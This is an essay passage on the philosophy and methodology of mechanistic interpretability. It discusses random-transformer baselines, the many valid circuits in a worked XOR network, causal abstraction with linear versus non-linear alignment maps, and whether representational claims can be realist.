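Researchers can also check a method by applying it to a transformer with random weights. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that autoencoders trained on random models can get labels that score about as well as those for trained models. A random transformer has learned nothing about language, but its activations still depend on the tokens it receives. An autoencoder entry that responds to a particular token could therefore have an accurate description even though the model has not learned to use it.

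Gerasimov and colleagues found the same problem with labels for a random GPT-2, but a far smaller share of its dictionary entries was stable across seeds than in the trained model. Checking several seeds is therefore worthwhile, although it doesn't tell us what the stable entries represent. By contrast, a good label on one entry is very weak evidence for a representational claim, since an entry from a model that represents nothing could get an equally good label.

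### Two circuits for XOR

Circuits raise the same problem in a form small enough to work through by hand. The XOR ("exclusive or") of two inputs is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Here is an invented network that computes it with four neurons:

p = ReLU(x − y)

q = ReLU(y − x)

u = ReLU(x + y)

v = ReLU(x + y − 0.5)

The output is p + q + 3u − 4v, and anything above 0.5 counts as a 1.

| x, y | p | q | u | v | p + q | 3u − 4v | Output |
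|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Either pair of neurons, p and q or u and v, gives the right answer without the other. A researcher who finds p and q will conclude that the network checks whether only x is 1 or only y is 1, while one who finds u and v will conclude that it checks whether at least one input is 1 and then rules out the case where both are. Both explanations are equally good if the standard is how well each circuit reproduces the behaviour by itself. We can accept both, because the network computes the answer twice and adds the results.

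The circuit made up of u and v also has two readings. In the first, u registers that at least one input is 1 whenever its value is 1 or more, and v registers that both are 1 only when its value is 1.5. In the second, u registers that both inputs are 1 only when its value is 2, and v registers that at least one is 1 whenever its value is 0.5 or more. Both readings fit all four inputs and give the right answer, but they can't both be right about what u stands for.

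In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted incompatible explanations of trained networks. They call two explanations incompatible if they have the same goal and simplify the network in the same way, but describe different algorithms or locate the same algorithm in different places. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, then tested every possible circuit. Eighty-five circuits reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly, and each could be consistently interpreted as logic gates in about 536 ways on average.

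They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two algorithms and looking for places where the network might implement them. They found 159 mappings that passed every intervention test, including some for each algorithm. The median number of circuit readings rose from 38 in networks with two neurons in each hidden layer to 910,000 in networks with five, and none of the networks had exactly one.

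These numbers probably overstate the problem, because many of the explanations are likely to differ only slightly. XOR is also so simple that even a tiny network has capacity to spare. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, though not beyond four gates. A larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Méloux and colleagues accept that large transformers may be different, but think anyone who relies on this should explain why.

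### Causal abstraction

The 159 mappings passed a test based on causal abstraction, a widely used account of what it means for a network to implement an algorithm. An algorithm has variables, such as "at least one input is 1", and rules for computing each variable from earlier ones. An alignment map translates the network's activations into values of these variables. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if changing a variable in the algorithm always has the same effect on the answer as the corresponding change in the network. Researchers usually test this by replacing a variable's value, in both the algorithm and the network, with its value from a run on another input and recording how often the two answers match.

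This test can decide between the two readings of u. We run the network on (1, 0) but replace u with 2, its value on (1, 1). If u registers that at least one input is 1, the replacement doesn't change what it registers, and the answer should still be 1. If u registers that both inputs are 1, the algorithm should now rule this case out and answer 0. The network outputs 1 + 6 − 2 = 5, which counts as a 1, so the second reading fails. The first reading also passes every other replacement of u or v alone.

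The strength of this test depends on which alignment maps we allow. Here the map only had to compare one neuron's value with a threshold. Researchers working with language models more often allow any rotation of the activations, so that a variable can correspond to a direction or a subspace. But nothing in the definition rules out more complicated maps, as Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, point out. They proved that if we allow any reversible map, however complicated, every algorithm that solves a task is an abstraction of every network that solves it, given some further assumptions:

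- The inputs can be put in a list, which may be infinite, as texts can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
- Some setting of each layer's activations leads to each possible output.
- The algorithm's steps can fit the order of the network's layers.

The second assumption helps explain the result. If no two inputs produce the same activations, each activation vector identifies its input. A complicated enough map can then pair each vector with the values that the algorithm's variables have for that input. For any combination of values that an intervention might produce, the map can also pick out a vector that leads to the required answer. The XOR network gives a different set of values for p, q, u and v on each of its four inputs, so a map could attach any labels to those four sets, and the map would then perform the computation that we wanted to attribute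 to the network.

Sutter and colleagues found such maps in practice. One of their tasks was to complete a text in which two people, such as Juana and Kristi, find something and one gives it to the other. The algorithm for this task has one inner variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second. With a non-linear map, this algorithm matched randomly initialised Pythia models of every size they tried, with 100 per cent accuracy. A random model can't do the task, so the theorem doesn't cover this case, and the map must have supplied the solution itself.

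The layers in which a variable appears also depend on the kind of map used to find it. In a small network that compared two pairs of inputs, linear maps matched the variable for whether the inputs in a pair were equal in the first two layers, but did much worse in the third. Non-linear maps matched it almost perfectly in all three. A researcher using linear maps would conclude that the network stops representing equality as a separate variable before the last layer, while one using non-linear maps would conclude that the network still represents it there.

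### Restricting the maps and testing them on new inputs

One reply is to allow only linear maps. In the largest Pythia model Sutter and colleagues tested, linear maps came close to a perfect match only after full training, and their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own. Non-linear maps did well even before the model could do the task. This makes linear maps look more trustworthy, but Sutter's group admits that it can't formalize this intuition. Allowing only linear maps also hides anything the model encodes non-linearly. The same trade-off arises with probes, which Harding wants to keep linear and small unless there is evidence against doing so.

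Restricting the maps doesn't guarantee a unique answer either. Méloux et al. tied each variable to a group of neurons, without rotating the activations, and still found 159 mappings. The restriction prevents the trivial result, in which everything matches everything, but still allows multiple mappings.

Testing on new inputs is a better safeguard, because a map that has only memorised the right values for its training examples can't supply them for new ones. When Sutter and colleagues tested a non-linear map on names it hadn't seen in training, it matched the algorithm poorly. A claim that a model represents who gave the mango to whom presumably covers other names too, so the test checks something the claim already implies.

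How much researchers can learn this way depends on how the inputs vary. Joshi and colleagues give the example of texts in which sentiment and topic always change together. However many of these texts researchers have, they can't use them to tell a state for sentiment from a state for topic. Joshi and colleagues recommend claiming only what the evidence determines, and treating explanations as equivalent when the evidence can't distinguish them. For some methods, researchers have proved what the evidence determines. For example, one kind of autoencoder uses pairs of texts that differ in a few concepts, and can recover those concepts up to their order and scale if the concepts vary in certain ways.

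Control is a weaker test. Méloux and colleagues suggest that several explanations may serve equally well if we only want to predict and change a model's output. One of these could be a direction that works through a normally dormant pathway. It would be useful for steering but wouldn't show what the model represents when nobody is steering it.

### Pluralism and conflicting contents

Williams and colleagues doubt that researchers should look for a single correct decomposition of a network. Biologists describe the same animal in terms of organs, cells and molecules. One explanation can treat a neuron's firing as a simple step, while another explains the firing by the opening and closing of ion channels. Neither level is the true one, and which matters more depends on what the researcher wants to know. Williams's group calls this explanatory pluralism and would judge a decomposition by how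 well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, not by whether it matches a unique underlying structure.

This convincingly answers much of the evidence from dictionaries. If a vector represents a blue square, it also represents something blue, so a dictionary with six entries and one with nine can both be right. Base64 and its three subtypes are like a species and its varieties. Even the two circuits for XOR are compatible, since they describe different neurons and both circuits are at work.

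Pluralism doesn't help with the two readings of u, which concern the same neuron at the same level. Suppose a fault raises u from 1 to 2 on the input (1, 0). The neuron is still right if u stands for "at least one input is 1", but it misrepresents the input if u stands for "both inputs are 1". A pluralist can't accept both readings and still say whether the network made a mistake. The difference also can't be a matter of what we want to explain, because both readings explain how the network computes XOR. We don't need pluralism in this case, because the replacement test has already ruled out the second reading.

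Harder cases arise when two conflicting readings pass every test we can think of. Méloux and colleagues compare such cases to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions. Physicists can use whichever is convenient. If we treat content as a matter of convenience, as Egan does, the two readings are just two glosses on the same mechanism. A realist about content can't say this, because realists hold that there is a fact about whether the state misrepresented the input.

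I think a realist's best option is to assert only what the readings that survive testing have in common. If we couldn't choose between the readings of u, we could still say that u carries information about how many inputs are 1 and that the output depends on u. But we couldn't say when u would be wrong, so this would be less than a full representational claim. A full claim therefore requires the decompositions that survive testing to agree about the state in question, but it doesn't require one true decomposition of the whole network.

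### A logic of inference

Barez and colleagues list the relation between interpretation and truth among the field's open problems. Hu and colleagues argue that the field has become good at finding things inside models but lacks explicit rules for what to conclude from them. They propose a cycle of questions for researchers to ask:

- How much does the result depend on the way we measured it?
- Is a neuron, a feature, a circuit or some larger pattern the right thing to study?
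- Does the model use the information we found?
- What does the component do with it?
- How do the components depend on one another?
- What stays the same across seeds, tasks and models?

In the second question, the choice of unit is a hypothesis that researchers can test by looking at larger and smaller units. In the prefrontal cortex, for example, researchers can still decode a task from a population of neurons after excluding every neuron that responds selectively to it. Someone who studied only the selective neurons would have missed the task information in the rest of the population.

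To show how components can depend on one another, Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on mice preparing to move. When researchers briefly silenced the relevant area in one half of the brain, its activity soon returned to normal. When they silenced both halves, it didn't recover in time. Each half can therefore maintain the plan and help restore it in the other. The XOR network is similarly redundant, since removing either p and q or u and v leaves its answers unchanged. Only removing both pairs shows that it needs one of them, so a researcher who stopped after removing one pair might conclude that the pair did nothing.

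The proposal mostly lists gaps that evidence can leave, without saying how to choose between explanations that answer all of these questions equally well or how stable a result has to be. But the last question is useful for deciding how to state a representational claim. Hu and colleagues cite the finding that unstable dictionary entries lie in stable subspaces, and other work in which the algorithm stays much the same while the components that carry it out change. In such cases, researchers should attribute the content to whatever stays the same. For example, if another seed produces different entries within the same plane, "this plane represents the day of the week" remains true, but "this entry represents Tuesday" may not.
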